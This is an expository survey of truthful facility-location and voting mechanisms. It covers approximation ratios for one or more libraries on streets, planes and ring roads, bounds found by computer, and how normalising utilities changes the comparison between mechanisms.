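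Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lottery chooses the leftmost report, the rightmost report and the midpoint between them with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Later papers call it Left-Right-Middle, or LRM. If the leftmost and rightmost reports are a distance D apart, the longest walk is D when the lottery picks either of them and D/2 when it picks the midpoint, so it averages 3D/4. The optimum is D/2, which gives a ratio of 3/2 unless all the residents live at the same address.

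To derive these probabilities, let the midpoint have probability q and each extreme (1 − q)/2. Suppose a resident exaggerates her position to pull the midpoint towards her, and this moves one extreme report outwards by Δ. The midpoint moves by Δ/2, which reduces her expected distance to the facility by at most qΔ/2. The extreme report moves Δ further from her, which increases her expected distance by (1 − q)Δ/2. She therefore cannot gain by lying if q is at most 1/2. The ratio is 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q, which falls as q rises, so the best choice is q = 1/2, with a ratio of 3/2.

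Lying in the other direction does not help either. If the leftmost resident reports an address further right, the leftmost report and the midpoint both move away from her, and the rightmost report moves away or stays put.

The two outermost residents can also lie together. Suppose they live at 0 and 1, and move their reports inwards by Δ₁ and Δ₂. The expected walk, originally 1/2 for each, becomes 1/2 + (Δ₁ − Δ₂)/2 for the resident at 0 and 1/2 + (Δ₂ − Δ₁)/2 for the resident at 1. The two expected walks still add up to 1, so one resident can gain only if the other loses. LRM is therefore group strategyproof in the weaker sense.

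No lottery that is truthful in expectation has a ratio below 3/2. Suppose two residents live at 0 and 1. Wherever the library goes, their walks add up to at least 1, so at least one resident expects to walk 1/2 or more. Suppose it is the resident at 1. If she reported 2, the town would draw a site as if the residents lived at 0 and 2. Under a truthful lottery this lie cannot help her, so the expected distance from 1 to the site drawn for 0 and 2 must also be at least 1/2.

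If the residents really live at 0 and 2, the best site is 1, where the longest walk is 1. If the library is at distance d from that site, the longest walk is 1 + d. The expected value of d is at least 1/2, so the expected longest walk is at least 3/2, against an optimum of 1. If instead the resident at 0 expects to walk 1/2 or more, the same argument works with residents at −1 and 1. Additional residents can live at 1/2 in every input without changing the argument.

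### Linking two inputs with a lie

Both lower bounds come from the same method. Take two inputs, x and x′, that differ only in agent i's address. If she lives at xᵢ, she can turn x into x′ by lying, and if she lives at xᵢ′, she can do the reverse. A truthful rule f therefore satisfies

|xᵢ − f(x)| ≤ |xᵢ − f(x′)| and |xᵢ′ − f(x′)| ≤ |xᵢ′ − f(x)|

A lower bound can be proved by finding two inputs, x and x′, for which every site close to the optimum on x either violates one of these conditions or leads to a bad result on x′. The proof does not need to describe all truthful rules. Nisan and Ronen's lower bound of 2 for scheduling works the same way. In their proof, one owner's times change in a way that alters the best assignment, but a truthful mechanism must keep the original assignment.

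The method gives no lower bound above 1 on the approximation ratio for the social cost with two residents. If they live at 0 and 0.6, a truthful rule may still have to build at 0.6, but every site from 0 to 0.6 gives the same total walking distance. Building at 0.6 instead of the midpoint increases the maximum cost but not the sum.

Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye (2014), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location*, extended the argument to objectives between the social cost and the maximum cost. They raise each walk to a power p, add the results and take the pth root, which gives the social cost at p = 1 and approaches the maximum cost as p grows. For residents at 0 and 1, the objective is 1 if the library is at either end and 2^(1/p − 1) if it is at the midpoint. The objective at either end is therefore 2^(1 − 1/p) times the optimum, and the same pair of inputs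 shows that no deterministic truthful rule can have a smaller ratio.

The median achieves this ratio for every p and any number of residents. The ratio is 1 for the sum, √2 (about 1.41) for p = 2, and 2 for the maximum. A town that has to use a deterministic rule and accepts the ratio as its measure can therefore choose the median without first deciding how much weight to give long walks.

For p = 2, a lottery by Michal Feldman and Yoav Wilf has a ratio of (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21. For whole numbers p above 2, Feigenbaum and colleagues considered lotteries that give fixed probabilities to particular agents' reports, to order statistics and to the optimal site. As the number of agents grows, none of these lotteries has a better ratio than the median. Feigenbaum and colleagues noted that all the lotteries proposed until then were of this kind, so a different kind might still do better.

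### What payments change

Payments remove the conflict between truthfulness and minimising the maximum cost. Under Procaccia and Tennenholtz's payment scheme, a resident always minimises the sum of their walk and payment by reporting truthfully. The resident at 0.6 in the lower-bound argument therefore gains nothing by reporting 1, and the town can build at the midpoint whether the residents live at 0 and 0.6 or at 0 and 1.

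The ratio of 1 is based only on the walks. With residents at 0 and 1, each walks 1/2 and pays 1/2, for a total of 1, which is as much as the worse-off resident bears when the town builds at one end and charges nothing. Economists usually leave payments out of the objective because the money goes to someone else, in this case the town. If the town also cared about what residents pay, this outcome would not be optimal.

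### Obvious strategyproofness

Truthfulness also has stronger versions, because people do not always recognise that honesty is their best choice. Honest bidding is optimal both in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid and in an auction where the price rises until one bidder is left. In laboratory experiments, participants bid honestly more often in the rising auction. The economist Shengwu Li proposed a condition called obvious strategyproofness, which the rising auction meets and the sealed-bid auction does not.

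The condition treats a mechanism as a sequence of questions. Whenever an agent has to answer, the worst result she could still get by being honest must be at least as good as the best result she could get by lying. She can then see that honesty is best without working out what the others might do.

The median rule fails this test. Suppose a town asks several residents for their addresses, and the first to answer lives at 0. If she is honest, the library could end up a mile away, if all the others live there, whereas if she lies, it could end up at 0, if all the others live at 0. Lying never helps her, whatever the others report, but to see this she has to compare honesty with lying separately for each set of reports they might make.

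Ferraioli and Ventre (2017), in *Obvious Strategyproofness Needs Monitoring for Good Approximations*, proved that no obviously strategyproof mechanism has a ratio below n − 1 for the social cost. To see why, suppose such a mechanism for five residents has a ratio of 3.9. Some resident is the first to answer a question that affects the outcome. Suppose she lives at 0, and her answer distinguishes living at 0 from living at 1.

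If she answers honestly, the other four might all live at 60. The optimum is then to build at 60, for a total walk of 60. A library at distance d from her, on the side towards the others, gives a total of d + 4(60 − d) = 240 − 3d. A ratio of 3.9 allows at most 234, so d must be at least 2. If she answers as if she lived at 1, the others might all live at 1. The library must then go to 1, because a mechanism with a finite ratio must build where all reports agree. Her shortest possible walk if she lies is 1, while her longest possible walk if she is honest is at least 2, so the mechanism is not obviously strategyproof.

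With the group of four further away, the same argument rules out any ratio below 4, and with n residents it rules out any ratio below n − 1. A dictatorship, in which the town asks one person and builds at her favourite site, achieves n − 1. The town can also start at the left end of the street, ask at each address in turn whether anyone lives there, and build at the first yes, which puts the library at the leftmost resident's address. Honesty is obviously best here too, and the ratio is the same, since the other n − 1 residents may all live together further along the street.

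Payments do not improve this ratio. Suppose the first answer that matters distinguishes between 0 and a nearby address δ. In input A the resident lives at δ and all the others live at 0. In input B she lives at 0 and all the others live at 1. When she answers, she doesn't know where the others live, so the condition has to hold between A and B. If she lives at δ, honesty in A must cost her no more than lying in B. If she lives at 0, honesty in B must cost her no more than lying in A. Each cost includes her payment, but adding the two conditions cancels the payments:

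|δ − f(A)| + |f(B)| ≤ |δ − f(B)| + |f(A)|

To achieve a ratio below n − 1, a mechanism must place the library in A to the left of δ. It must then place the library in B at δ or to its left, because the inequality fails for any point to the right of δ. But n − 1 people in B live at 1, so their total walk approaches n − 1 times the optimum as δ shrinks.

The optimum becomes possible again if the mechanism combines payments with monitoring, under which a resident who overstates her distance to the library must bear the distance she stated. Ferraioli and Ventre compare this to an employer who reimburses expenses only against receipts. The town pays each resident her stated distance, so an honest resident has a total cost of zero, wherever the others live. Overstating her distance also gives zero, because she must bear the full distance she is paid for, and understating it leaves her with a loss.

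This works for any way of choosing the site, including the midpoint. A town without funds can charge each resident the length of the street minus her stated distance, so that distance plus charge is the same for every honest resident. With monitoring but no payments, the bound remains n − 1.

The table shows the best possible ratio for n residents under each set of requirements.

| Requirement | Social cost | Maximum cost |
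|---|---|---|
| Truthful and deterministic, no payments | 1 | 2 |
| Truthful in expectation, no payments | 1 | 3/2 |
| Truthful, with payments | 1 | 1 |
| Obviously strategyproof and deterministic, no payments | n − 1 | 2 |
| Obviously strategyproof, with payments and monitoring | 1 | 1 |

When the objective is the maximum cost and there are no payments, a deterministic rule can be obviously strategyproof without any increase in the ratio. A dictatorship always places the facility between the two extreme residents, so its ratio is 2, and no deterministic truthful rule has a lower one. The median has the same ratio, although with a hundred residents the total distance walked can be 99 times as long under a dictatorship as under the median.

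## Finding the best possible ratio for two or more facilities

When a town builds one library on a street, placing it at the median of the residents' locations is truthful and minimizes the social cost, which is the total walking distance. With two libraries, each resident walks to the nearer one, and truthfulness conflicts with optimality even for the social cost.

The best pair of sites is still easy to find. In some best solution, everyone to the left of a certain point uses one library, everyone to the right uses the other, and each library stands at the median of its group. With n residents there are only n − 1 ways to split the street, so the town can try them all. The town therefore needs an approximation only because of incentives, not computing time, as Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) point out in *Anchoring for Truthfulness*.

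Suppose three residents live at 0, two at 5 and one at 16. The best sites for two libraries are 0 and 16, for a total walk of 10. Building at 0 and 5 would give 11. Now one of the residents at 5 claims to live at 7. According to the reports, libraries at 0 and 16 would give a total of 12, while libraries at 0 and 7 would give 2 + 9 = 11, so the town builds at 0 and 7. Her walk falls from 5 to 2, and the true total rises from 10 to 13. She could never pull the median towards her by lying if there were one library, but with two, her lie changes how the town groups the residents and so moves a library closer to her.

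### Two-Extremes and its worst case

Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed a truthful rule called Two-Extremes, which places one library at the leftmost reported address and the other at the rightmost. The two outermost residents have no reason to lie, because each gets a library at her own address. Any other resident can move a library only by reporting an address beyond one of the ends, which moves that library further away from her.

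Two-Extremes does badly if one resident lives at 0, n − 2 live at 1 and one lives far away. It builds libraries at 0 and at the far address, so n − 2 people each walk a distance of 1. If the libraries were at 1 and at the far address, only the resident at 0 would have to walk, also a distance of 1. The ratio on this input is therefore n − 2, or 98 in a town of 100.

No input gives a worse ratio. The best solution splits the people into two groups, each served by one library. Let D be the distance between the outermost members of the left group. Wherever that group's library stands, its members walk at least D in total. Under Two-Extremes, the leftmost member walks nothing and each of the others walks at most D. A group has at most n − 1 members, so at most n − 2 of them walk, and their total is at most n − 2 times the group's total in the best solution. The same argument applies to the right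 group.

Researchers took several years to prove that no deterministic truthful rule achieves a ratio below n − 2. According to the survey by Chan and colleagues, the lower bound rose from 3/2 to almost 2, then to one that grows in proportion to n, and finally to n − 2, which Dimitris Fotakis and Christos Tzamos proved.

Fotakis and Tzamos also proved that with three or more libraries, no deterministic truthful rule that treats all residents alike has a finite ratio, even when there is only one more resident than there are libraries. For example, suppose four residents live at 0, 0.01, 1 and 2, and the town always builds at the first, second and fourth reports from the left. The resident at 1 then walks 0.99, while with libraries at 0, 1 and 2 the total walk would be 0.01. The ratio is 99, and it grows without limit as the two left-hand residents move closer together.

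### The Proportional mechanism

Lotteries avoid this growth. In 2010 Pinyan Lu, Xiaorui Sun, Yajun Wang and Zeyuan Allen Zhu introduced the Proportional mechanism for two facilities. It picks one resident uniformly at random and builds the first library at her reported address. It then picks another resident with probability proportional to her distance from the first library, and builds the second library at her reported address.

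Suppose four residents live at 0, 1, 1 and 5. The best sites are 1 and 5, with a total walk of 1.

| First library | Probability | Second library | Expected total walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1 with probability 2/7 (total 4), or 5 with probability 5/7 (total 2) | 18/7 ≈ 2.57 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 with probability 1/5 (total 4), or 5 with probability 4/5 (total 1) | 8/5 = 1.60 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 0 with probability 5/13 (total 2), or 1 with probability 8/13 (total 1) | 18/13 ≈ 1.38 |

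The average over the three rows is about 1.79, slightly better than the 2 that Two-Extremes gives.

The mechanism is truthful in expectation. A resident whom the town picks first gets a library at her home if she was honest. Suppose instead that the first library stands at distance a from her. Let S be the sum of the other residents' distances from that library, and let A be the sum of the same distances, each multiplied by the walk she would have if the town picked that resident second. Her expected walk is A/(S + a) if she is honest. If she reports an address at distance e from her home and b from the first library, it is

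(A + b · min(a, e)) / (S + b)

This is smaller than A/(S + a) only if A(b − a) is greater than b · min(a, e) · (S + a). But she never walks further than a, so A is at most aS, and b is at most a + e. Together these bounds make A(b − a) at most b · min(a, e) · S, so she cannot gain by lying.

Lu and his co-authors proved that the Proportional Mechanism has a ratio of 4 for any number of residents, on a street or in any other metric space. In a town with one resident at 0, ninety-eight at 1 and one at 1000, its total distance is on average 3.76 times the optimum, compared with 98 times for Two-Extremes.

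### Mixing Proportional with Global Pair

The ratio of 4 remained the best known for sixteen years. In August 2026, Ma and Peng introduced a second lottery, called Global Pair, in *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*. It picks one pair from all pairs of residents, with probability proportional to the distance between the two.

Global Pair also has a ratio of exactly 4, but it does badly on different inputs. The table shows the expected total walking distance in two towns where the optimum is 1.

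| Residents | Two-Extremes | Proportional | Global Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at 0, 98 at 1, 1 at 1000 | 98 | 3.76 | 2.97 |
| 1 at 0, 50 at 1, 50 at 2 | 50 | 2.89 | 3.77 |

Ma and Peng measure the difference between such towns with a number they call dispersion. Take the best pair of libraries, let δ be the distance between them and let cᵢ be the walk of resident i. The dispersion is

h = Σ cᵢ · min(cᵢ/δ, 1) / Σ cᵢ

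The value of h is always between 0 and 1, and it is small if the people who walk go a short distance compared with the distance between the libraries. In the table's first town, only one person walks in the best solution. She walks 1 and the libraries are 999 apart, so h is about 0.001. In the other town she also walks 1, but the libraries are 1 apart, so h is 1.

Ma and Peng proved that the cost is at most 3 + h times the optimum under Global Pair and at most 4 − h/2 times the optimum under Proportional. Running Proportional with probability 2/3 and Global Pair with probability 1/3 gives a bound of 2/3 · (4 − h/2) + 1/3 · (3 + h) = 11/3, or about 3.667, for every h. The mixture is truthful because the choice between the two lotteries does not depend on the reports. Its ratio is exactly 11/3 in spaces of any dimension.

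The mixture is truthful in fewer settings than Proportional. Global Pair is truthful on a street, in the plane and on any road network without loops, but Ma and Peng found a network with loops where one of fourteen residents gains by lying.

Jia (2026) independently arrived at the same mixture in *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location* and worked out its exact ratio on a street for every choice of probabilities. The ratio is lowest, at (74 + 4√3)/23 or about 3.519, when the mixture runs Proportional about 52% of the time.

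### Raising the lower bound with a block of residents

Before 2026, the best lower bound for lotteries was 1.045, proved in 2009. The proof compared two inputs that differ in one isolated resident's report, so truthfulness restricted only that resident's expected walk. Ma and Peng also compare two inputs that differ by one resident's lie, but they place that resident in a crowd.

Suppose 100 residents live at 0, 59 at 1/2 and 100 at 1. The best locations for two libraries are 0 and 1, which give a total distance of 29.5. Now suppose one of the residents at 1/2 reports that she lives at −100. If she did, the best locations would be −100 and 1/2, with a total distance of 100.

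Under a truthful lottery, a person at 1/2 cannot shorten their expected walk by lying. If the town always chooses the best sites for the honest reports, their expected walk when they report honestly is 1/2. The expected walk from 1/2 must therefore be at least 1/2 when the reports also include −100. In a town where those reports are true, 58 people live at 1/2, and the total expected walk is at least 129, or 1.29 times the optimum.

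If the lottery builds at 1/2 with a probability of about 0.29 when the reports are the honest ones, its ratio is about 1.205 in both towns. To show that no truthful lottery does better, Ma and Peng multiply the total walk in the original town by 58/41 and add the total in the town with a true resident at −100. This sum is at least 170.7 under every truthful lottery, while the optimal placements give 141.7, so the ratio in at least one of the towns is 170.7/141.7 or more. With larger crowds in the best proportions, the bound approaches (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207.

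For the maximum cost, the range is much narrower. Two-Extremes has a ratio of 2, the best possible for a deterministic rule. For lotteries, *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location* (2026) gives a lower bound of 3/2 and an upper bound of 5/3, both from Procaccia and Tennenholtz.

### Three libraries

Lu and his co-authors asked in 2010 whether a truthful lottery for three or more libraries could have a ratio that does not grow with n, the number of residents. Their lottery for three libraries had a ratio of n − 1, and Fotakis and Tzamos later found one with a ratio of at most n for any number of libraries.

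Two papers answered the question for three libraries in August 2026. Jia's Product-Gap mechanism picks three residents with probability proportional to the product of the two gaps between neighbouring addresses. With residents at 0, 1, 4 and 7, the possible sets have these weights:

- 0, 1 and 4 have weight 1 · 3 = 3.
- 0, 1 and 7 have weight 1 · 6 = 6.
- 0, 4 and 7 have weight 4 · 3 = 12.
- 1, 4 and 7 have weight 3 · 3 = 9.

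The weights add up to 30, so the town builds at 0, 4 and 7 with probability 12/30. The expected total walk is 1.6, and the optimum is 1. Jia proved that the mechanism is truthful in expectation for three libraries and has a ratio of exactly 6. Aziz and colleagues proved a ratio of at most 8 for a related lottery found by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That lottery picks one resident uniformly at random and then uses the same weights for the other two.

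With four or more libraries, residents can sometimes gain by lying under both lotteries. In Jia's example for four libraries, which has more than 10³⁰ residents, lying shortens one resident's expected walk by about three parts in a million. If everyone reported honestly, Jia's mechanism would have a ratio of 2k for k libraries.

Limiting residents' choice of library makes the problem easier. Fotakis and Tzamos considered a rule under which a resident whose address the lottery picks must use the library at that address, even if another is closer to her home. A lie that draws a library to the wrong place then makes her travel farther than it would if she could use any library. The rule has a ratio of 4k for any number k of libraries.

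### One library in the plane or on a ring road

In a town that spreads in two directions, a truthful rule may not minimize the total walk even for one library. The town can build at the median of the residents' east–west positions and the median of their north–south positions. This rule, the coordinate-wise median, is truthful. Suppose 50 residents live a mile east of a crossroads, 50 live a mile north of it and one lives at the crossroads. Both medians are at the crossroads, so the total walk is 100 miles. A library halfway between the two large groups would reduce it to about 71.4 miles, so the ratio on this input is 1.40. The rule's worst-case ratio is √2, or about 1.414, and no deterministic truthful rule that treats all residents alike has a lower one.

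*Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Barak, 2026) shows that a lottery can do better. The town turns the axes by a random angle and then takes the median along each new axis. In the example, if the axes turn by 45 degrees, the library goes halfway between the two large groups. The lottery is universally truthful because the angle does not depend on the reports and the median rule is truthful for every angle.

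Placing the facility at the coordinate-wise median, with the axes rotated by a random angle, has an approximation ratio of exactly 4/π, or about 1.273. The grid distance between two points, measured along the axes as on a grid of streets, is never shorter than the straight-line distance. The coordinate-wise median minimises the total grid distance, so the residents' total straight-line walk to it is at most the total grid distance to the optimal site. Averaged over all angles, the grid distance between two points is 4/π times the straight-line distance, so the expected total walk is at most 4/π times the optimum.

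Chan and colleagues independently proved the same ratio in their study of the plane. They also found that the advantage of turning the axes depends on the objective. If the objective is the square root of the sum of the squared walking distances, the random angle doesn't improve on √2. Feldman and Wilf's lottery builds at the average of all addresses with probability 1/2 and otherwise at a random resident's address. Its ratio for this objective is about 1.21 on a street, and the same guarantee holds in the plane.

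Barak also proved that a lottery that builds only at reported addresses has a ratio of at least 4/π for the social cost. If many residents are evenly spaced around a circle, the best site is the centre, and building at any reported address makes the total distance about 4/π times the optimum. For lotteries in general, *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location* reports that no lower bound is known for this objective.

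Schummer and Vohra proved in 2002 that, on a ring road around a lake, every deterministic truthful rule that can choose any site is a dictatorship, so its ratio is n − 1. Building at a random resident's address reduces this to 2 − 2/n on any road network. In *Improved Approximation Ratio for Strategyproof Facility Location on a Cycle* (2025), Rogowski and Dziubiński proved a ratio of 7/4 for odd numbers of residents. Their mechanism tosses a coin to choose between a random resident's address and a lottery that favours residents who have a long stretch of road opposite them. In September 2026, Hau Chan, Jianan Lin and Chenhao Wang proved a ratio of 3/2 for three or more residents.

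### Bounds found by computer

On more complicated road networks, researchers have begun to search for bounds by computer. *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs* (Rogowski and Dziubiński, 2026) does this for the social cost, with the network and the number of residents fixed.

To find a lower bound, researchers let residents report only addresses from a finite set. A lottery is then a finite table that gives the probability of each site for each list of reports. The truthfulness requirement and the bound on the ratio are linear inequalities in these probabilities, so finding the smallest possible ratio is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve routinely.

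The result also has to hold for mechanisms that can build anywhere. When a mechanism builds between two neighbouring points of the finite set of sites, Rogowski and Dziubiński replace that site with a lottery between the two points, with probabilities that leave the expected distance from every allowed address unchanged. This works if the set has enough points for the distance from each allowed address to change at a constant rate between neighbours. The finite mechanism is then truthful and no worse than the original, so a bound for finite tables applies to every truthful mechanism on the network.

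A lower bound comes with a certificate, which is a list of weights for the inequalities. Adding up the weighted inequalities shows that the ratio cannot be below a certain number, and anyone can check the sum with exact arithmetic. Ma and Peng's proof has the same form, with the weight of 58/41 worked out by hand.

For an upper bound, Rogowski and Dziubiński divide the possible lists of addresses into finitely many regions. In each region the mechanism is a lottery over simple rules, such as building at resident 1's address or at a fixed point, and the probabilities change linearly with the reports. A resident's expected walk is a sum of probabilities multiplied by distances, so it is a quadratic polynomial on small enough pieces. The mechanism is truthful if lying never shortens a resident's expected walk, which can be checked by testing whether each of finitely many quadratic polynomials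 is ever negative. A failed test gives the addresses at which someone could gain by lying. The same kind of test checks the ratio.

Language models wrote the search procedures for mechanisms and certificates, but the bounds depend only on the mathematics and the programs that check the results. For three residents on a ring road, the best ratio lies between 1.0591 and 1.10747. The mechanism that gives the upper bound has 23,400 regions. For three residents on a network of three equally long roads between two junctions, the best ratio lies between 1.0782 and 1.2028. Picking a random resident's address guarantees only 4/3 on this network.

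The same paper corrects an earlier result. In 2019 Reshef Meir published a lottery for three residents on a ring road with a claimed ratio of 7/6, and Rogowski and Dziubiński repeated the claim in 2025. The lottery is not truthful, and its ratio is higher than 7/6. On a ring 8 miles long with residents at 0, 3 and 4, the resident at 0 expects to walk 84/29 miles (about 2.90) if she is honest, but 95/33 miles (about 2.88) if she reports 1. With honest reports, the expected total walk for the three residents is about 1.18 times the optimum.

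### Comparing mechanisms when the bounds do not meet

The table lists the best known bounds on the ratio for several of these problems.

| Problem | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Two libraries on a street, deterministic, social cost | n − 2 | n − 2 |
| Two libraries on a street, lottery, social cost | 1.207 | 3.519 |
| Two libraries on a street, lottery, maximum cost | 1.5 | 1.667 |
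| One library in the plane, lottery, social cost | 1 | 1.273 |
| One library on a ring road, 3 residents, lottery, social cost | 1.059 | 1.107 |
| One library on a ring road, 4 residents, lottery, social cost | 1.089 | 1.250 |

The gap between the upper and lower bounds for a kind of mechanism limits how much a better mechanism of that kind could improve the ratio. If the bounds match, no improvement is possible. For three residents on a ring road, no truthful mechanism can reduce the best known ratio by more than about 4%. For two libraries on a street, a new lottery might reduce it by almost two thirds, or the current lottery might already be the best. The age of a bound is poor evidence of whether it can be improved, since the ratio of 4 for two libraries had stood since 2010 before two groups improved it in the same month.

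The ratio of a single mechanism may also be known only within a range. Rogowski and Dziubiński showed that their 2025 mechanism for ring roads has a ratio between 3/2 and 7/4, and their calculations suggested that it might be 3/2. These bounds would not show whether their mechanism was better than one with a ratio of exactly 1.6. In spaces of many dimensions, Barak could prove only that turning the axes at random gives a ratio between about 1.41 and 1.547. The ordinary coordinate-wise median has the same upper bound, so the bounds do not show whether turning the axes at random helps there.

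Showing that one mechanism has a better ratio than another requires an upper bound for the first and an input on which the second exceeds that bound. Ma and Peng provide both for two libraries. They prove that their mixture's ratio is at most 11/3, and they give inputs on which the ratios of Proportional and Global Pair each come arbitrarily close to 4.

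## How the choice of scale changes the comparison

Which of two mechanisms has the better ratio can depend on how the designer turns outcomes into numbers. On the street, the town can add up the residents' walks because a metre is the same length for everyone. Voters who score candidates have no such common unit, and even on the street the designer has to decide what counts as zero.

### Utilities without a common unit

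Economists usually define a person's utilities by her choices among lotteries. Suppose a voter likes A best and C least, and finds B exactly as good as a coin toss between A and C. Her utilities for A, B and C can then be 1, 0.5 and 0, or 100, 50 and 0, or 7, 6 and 5, because all three lists lead to the same choices. Multiplying her utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change her choices, but it can change the sum of several voters' utilities and the ratio between two such sums.

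Payments allow outcomes to be measured in dollars, a unit that mechanisms without money lack. Roughgarden's *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2014) considers only objectives with "cardinal meaning", for which it makes sense to say that one result is twice as good as another. His examples are a seller's revenue and the social welfare of agents who can pay each other.

Asking voters for the scale of their values does not help, because a truthful mechanism cannot use the answers. Suppose there are 100 voters and 100 candidates, and each voter values the candidate with her own number at 1 and the others at 0. Any lottery elects some candidate, say candidate 7, with probability at most 1/100. Now suppose voter 7 values him at 1,000,000. She still wants only the highest chance that he wins. If reporting the larger number raised that chance, she would have reported it when her value was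 1, so under a truthful lottery his chance is still at most 1/100. The optimum is now 1,000,000, and the lottery's expected total is at most about 10,001.

The ratio is therefore almost 100, and it approaches 100 as voter 7's value grows. Drawing a candidate at random without looking at the ballots already guarantees a ratio of 100. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) proves that, for any number of candidates m, no truthful lottery has a ratio below m when values are unrestricted and there are enough voters. The same problem arises when a mechanism assigns items to people. *Efficiency of Truthful and Symmetric Mechanisms in One-sided Matching* shows that a truthful mechanism can guarantee only about 1/n of the optimum in that setting.

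To get an informative ratio, researchers normalise each agent's utilities to a standard scale before adding them across agents. One method, unit-range, rescales each agent's values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The other, unit-sum, divides each agent's non-negative values by their total so that they add up to 1.

The two methods can disagree about which candidate is best. Suppose three voters like only A, and four like only B, C and D, all equally.

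| | Total for A | Total for B | Best candidate | Ratio if A wins | Ratio if B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value is 1 | 3 | 4 | B, C or D | 1.33 | 1 |
| Values sum to 1 | 3 | 1.33 | A | 1 | 2.25 |

A voter who likes three candidates has to split one point among them under unit-sum, but gives each of them a full point under unit-range.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen defended unit-range, which is arguably ad hoc, by citing range voting, which aims to maximise the same sum. Someone pointed out that range voting may not tell voters to give their least preferred candidate 0 and their favourite 1. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen answered that an instruction to score candidates from 0 to 1 makes no sense without some calibration, and that theirs is the most natural one. This is a fair defence of normalising but a weaker one of unit-range, because an election that gave each voter one point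 to divide among the candidates would also have a clear instruction, and it would aim to maximise the unit-sum total.

Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the other reasons that authors give for normalising utilities. One is fairness, since giving each voter one unit to spread over the candidates resembles giving each voter one vote. Another is that without normalisation, a rule that maximises the sum of utilities favours whoever has, or reports, the largest numbers. Aziz also lists a reason he calls somewhat "self-serving", that without normalisation there is little hope of proving a good ratio. The argument about voter 7 supports this last point.

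### How the normalisation changes the results

The choice of scale hardly matters for some problems. When n agents share out n items, random priority has a guarantee of order 1/√n under either normalisation, and Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that no truthful mechanism has one of a larger order.

In voting, the choice of scale matters once the mechanism has to be truthful. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) studies lotteries that use only the voters' rankings. Without truthfulness, the best ratio grows like √m under both normalisations, where m is the number of candidates. For truthful rules it grows like √(m log m) under unit-sum and like m^(2/3) under unit-range. Requiring truthfulness therefore worsens the ratio by a factor that grows only like √(log m) under unit-sum, but like m^(1/6) under unit-range.

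The normalisation can also change which of two truthful rules is better. With probability 1/2, the harmonic rule picks a candidate uniformly at random. Otherwise it picks one with probability proportional to a score, where each voter adds 1/k to the score of the candidate she ranks kth. This suits unit-sum, because a voter whose values add up to 1 can value her kth candidate at no more than 1/k, whereas under unit-range she may value that candidate at 1.

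The other rule comes from Lee's *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (2019). It too draws a candidate uniformly with probability 1/2. Otherwise it picks a random voter and elects one of her top m^(1/3) candidates with equal probability. Both rules are truthful on either scale, since they use only the rankings and a voter cannot gain by changing hers.

| | Values sum to 1 | Highest value is 1 |
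|---|---|---|
| Best lottery, truthful or not | √m | √m |
| Best truthful lottery | √(m log m) | m^(2/3) |
| Harmonic rule | √(m log m) | m^(2/3) · (log m)^(1/3) |
| Lee's rule | no better than m^(2/3) | m^(2/3) |

The entries give the order of growth, without constant factors. When there are many candidates, the harmonic rule is better under unit-sum and Lee's rule is slightly better under unit-range.

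An election with 1,000 candidates shows the weakness of Lee's rule under unit-sum. Suppose every voter values her top eleven candidates at 1/11 each and ranks candidate X eleventh, while the other 999 candidates share the remaining places evenly. Lee's rule uses only the top ten places, so X can win only through the uniform draw, with probability 1/2000. X has by far the highest total value, about 95 times the expected total under Lee's rule. The harmonic rule is about thirteen times as likely to elect X, which reduces the ratio to about 60.

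A third scale measures a voter's cost for a candidate as the distance between them in a space of opinions. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys work that uses this scale. The best deterministic rule that uses only voters' rankings has a ratio of 3 with these costs, compared with a ratio on the order of m² with unit-sum utilities, where m is the number of candidates.

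Electing the favourite of a random voter is truthful on every scale, but its approximation ratio depends strongly on the scale. Suppose 100 voters each have a different favourite, whom they value at 1, and all value the same second choice X at 0.9 and everyone else at 0. A random voter's favourite gives a total value of 1, while X would give 90. With distances, the ratio of this rule is at most 3 − 2/n for n voters. Let o be the best candidate, v the randomly drawn voter and w her favourite. Any other voter can reach w by going through o and then v. Since v is at least as close to w as to o, this detour adds at most twice the distance from v to o. Averaged over all v, the total distance is therefore at most three times the optimum, and the bound falls to 3 − 2/n because v herself needs no detour.

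The example of 100 voters with a common second choice, X, does not give as bad a ratio when costs are distances. If X is close to all the voters, they are close to one another, and each voter's favourite is fairly close to everybody.

Even when distances share a common unit, the bounds on the ratio can depend on how voters' weights are scaled. *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* (2026) studies rules that output a ranking of all the candidates, where each voter attaches her own hidden weights to the places in it. If all voters have the same weights, a constant ratio is possible. If they differ, the ratio of every rule is at least m/2 when each voter's weights add up to 1, and at least m/4 when her largest weight is 1. One rule achieves 8m + 3 and 4m + 1 respectively, so both lower bounds have the right order of growth.

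### Guarantees that need no comparison between people

The economist Lionel Robbins is usually cited for the more basic objection that nobody can compare one person's utility with another's, so a sum of utilities has no meaning on any scale. Aziz replies that a ratio for normalised welfare implies something that requires no comparison. If a mechanism always achieves at least half the maximum welfare, then no other outcome can give every agent at least twice her utility and some agent more than twice, because its total would be more than double the mechanism's. Multiplying one agent's utilities by a constant does not affect whether an outcome doubles her utility, so this holds whatever each agent's true scale is.

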